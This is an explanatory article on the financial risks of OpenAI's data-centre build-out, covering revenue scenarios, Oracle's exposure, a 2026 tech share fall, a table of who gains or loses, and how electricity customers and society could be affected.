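OpenAI's plans could go badly wrong even if the company does not fail. If its revenue grew by 50 percent a year after 2026 instead of 77 percent, it would take in about $475 billion between 2026 and 2030 instead of $760 billion. If its spending stayed the same, the outside cash it needed would double, from $278 billion to more than $560 billion. According to Semafor, OpenAI had raised a little over $180 billion in total by June 2026.

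OpenAI would more likely cut its spending. It has written that its partnerships "reduce execution risk, and preserve optionality as the technology changes". Keeping the option to wait is sensible management, but it may leave someone else with an empty building. Oracle is the most exposed, because it has borrowed tens of billions of dollars to build data centres and expects OpenAI to fill many of them.

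Shareholders bore some of this risk in the autumn of 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web reported. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. An index of chipmakers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. The fall in share prices makes the whole build-out more expensive, because suppliers whose shares have fallen can raise less money to invest in customers like OpenAI. It doesn't prove that the industry has overbuilt, since demand for AI was still growing quickly.

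| Who | Gains if demand is strong | Loses if demand is weak |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's investors | A large rise in the value of their shares | Much or all of their money |
| Suppliers such as Nvidia and Oracle | Years of sales and rent | Orders, tenants and the value of any OpenAI shares |
| Lenders to data centre builders | Interest | Part of what they lent |
| Electricity customers | Fixed costs shared more widely, if there is spare capacity | Payments for unused plants, unless a contract protects them |
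| Taxpayers | Tax revenue | Tax breaks already given, and the cost of any rescue |
| ChatGPT's users | Better and cheaper AI | Free services and low prices |

Altman's claim that everyone benefits is strongest for users. Rolfes estimates that about 910 million people use ChatGPT without paying, and that this costs OpenAI about $2.9 billion. In early 2026 the company spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned. Investors are in effect paying for a large part of the world to use AI, and people who have used it to learn something or to understand an illness will keep that benefit even if the investors lose everything.

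Electricity customers share the risks of the build-out without having chosen to, unlike the investors and suppliers, who would collect most of the profit. Many customers can gain only by using AI or through slightly lower bills. Each household would lose far less than an investor could, but a poor family that never uses ChatGPT could still pay more for electricity because of the build-out. Contracts like the one in Wisconsin can prevent much of this if regulators enforce them.

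Society could also get some use out of an overbuilt system, as it did after investors lost fortunes on British railways in the 1840s and on fibre-optic cables around 2000. Other companies bought the lines and cables cheaply and ran them for decades. AI chips, which account for most of a data centre's cost, would be less useful because they go out of date within a few years. The power stations and transmission lines would last much longer, and might be the most valuable part left over if they supplied clean energy and were built where other people could use them.
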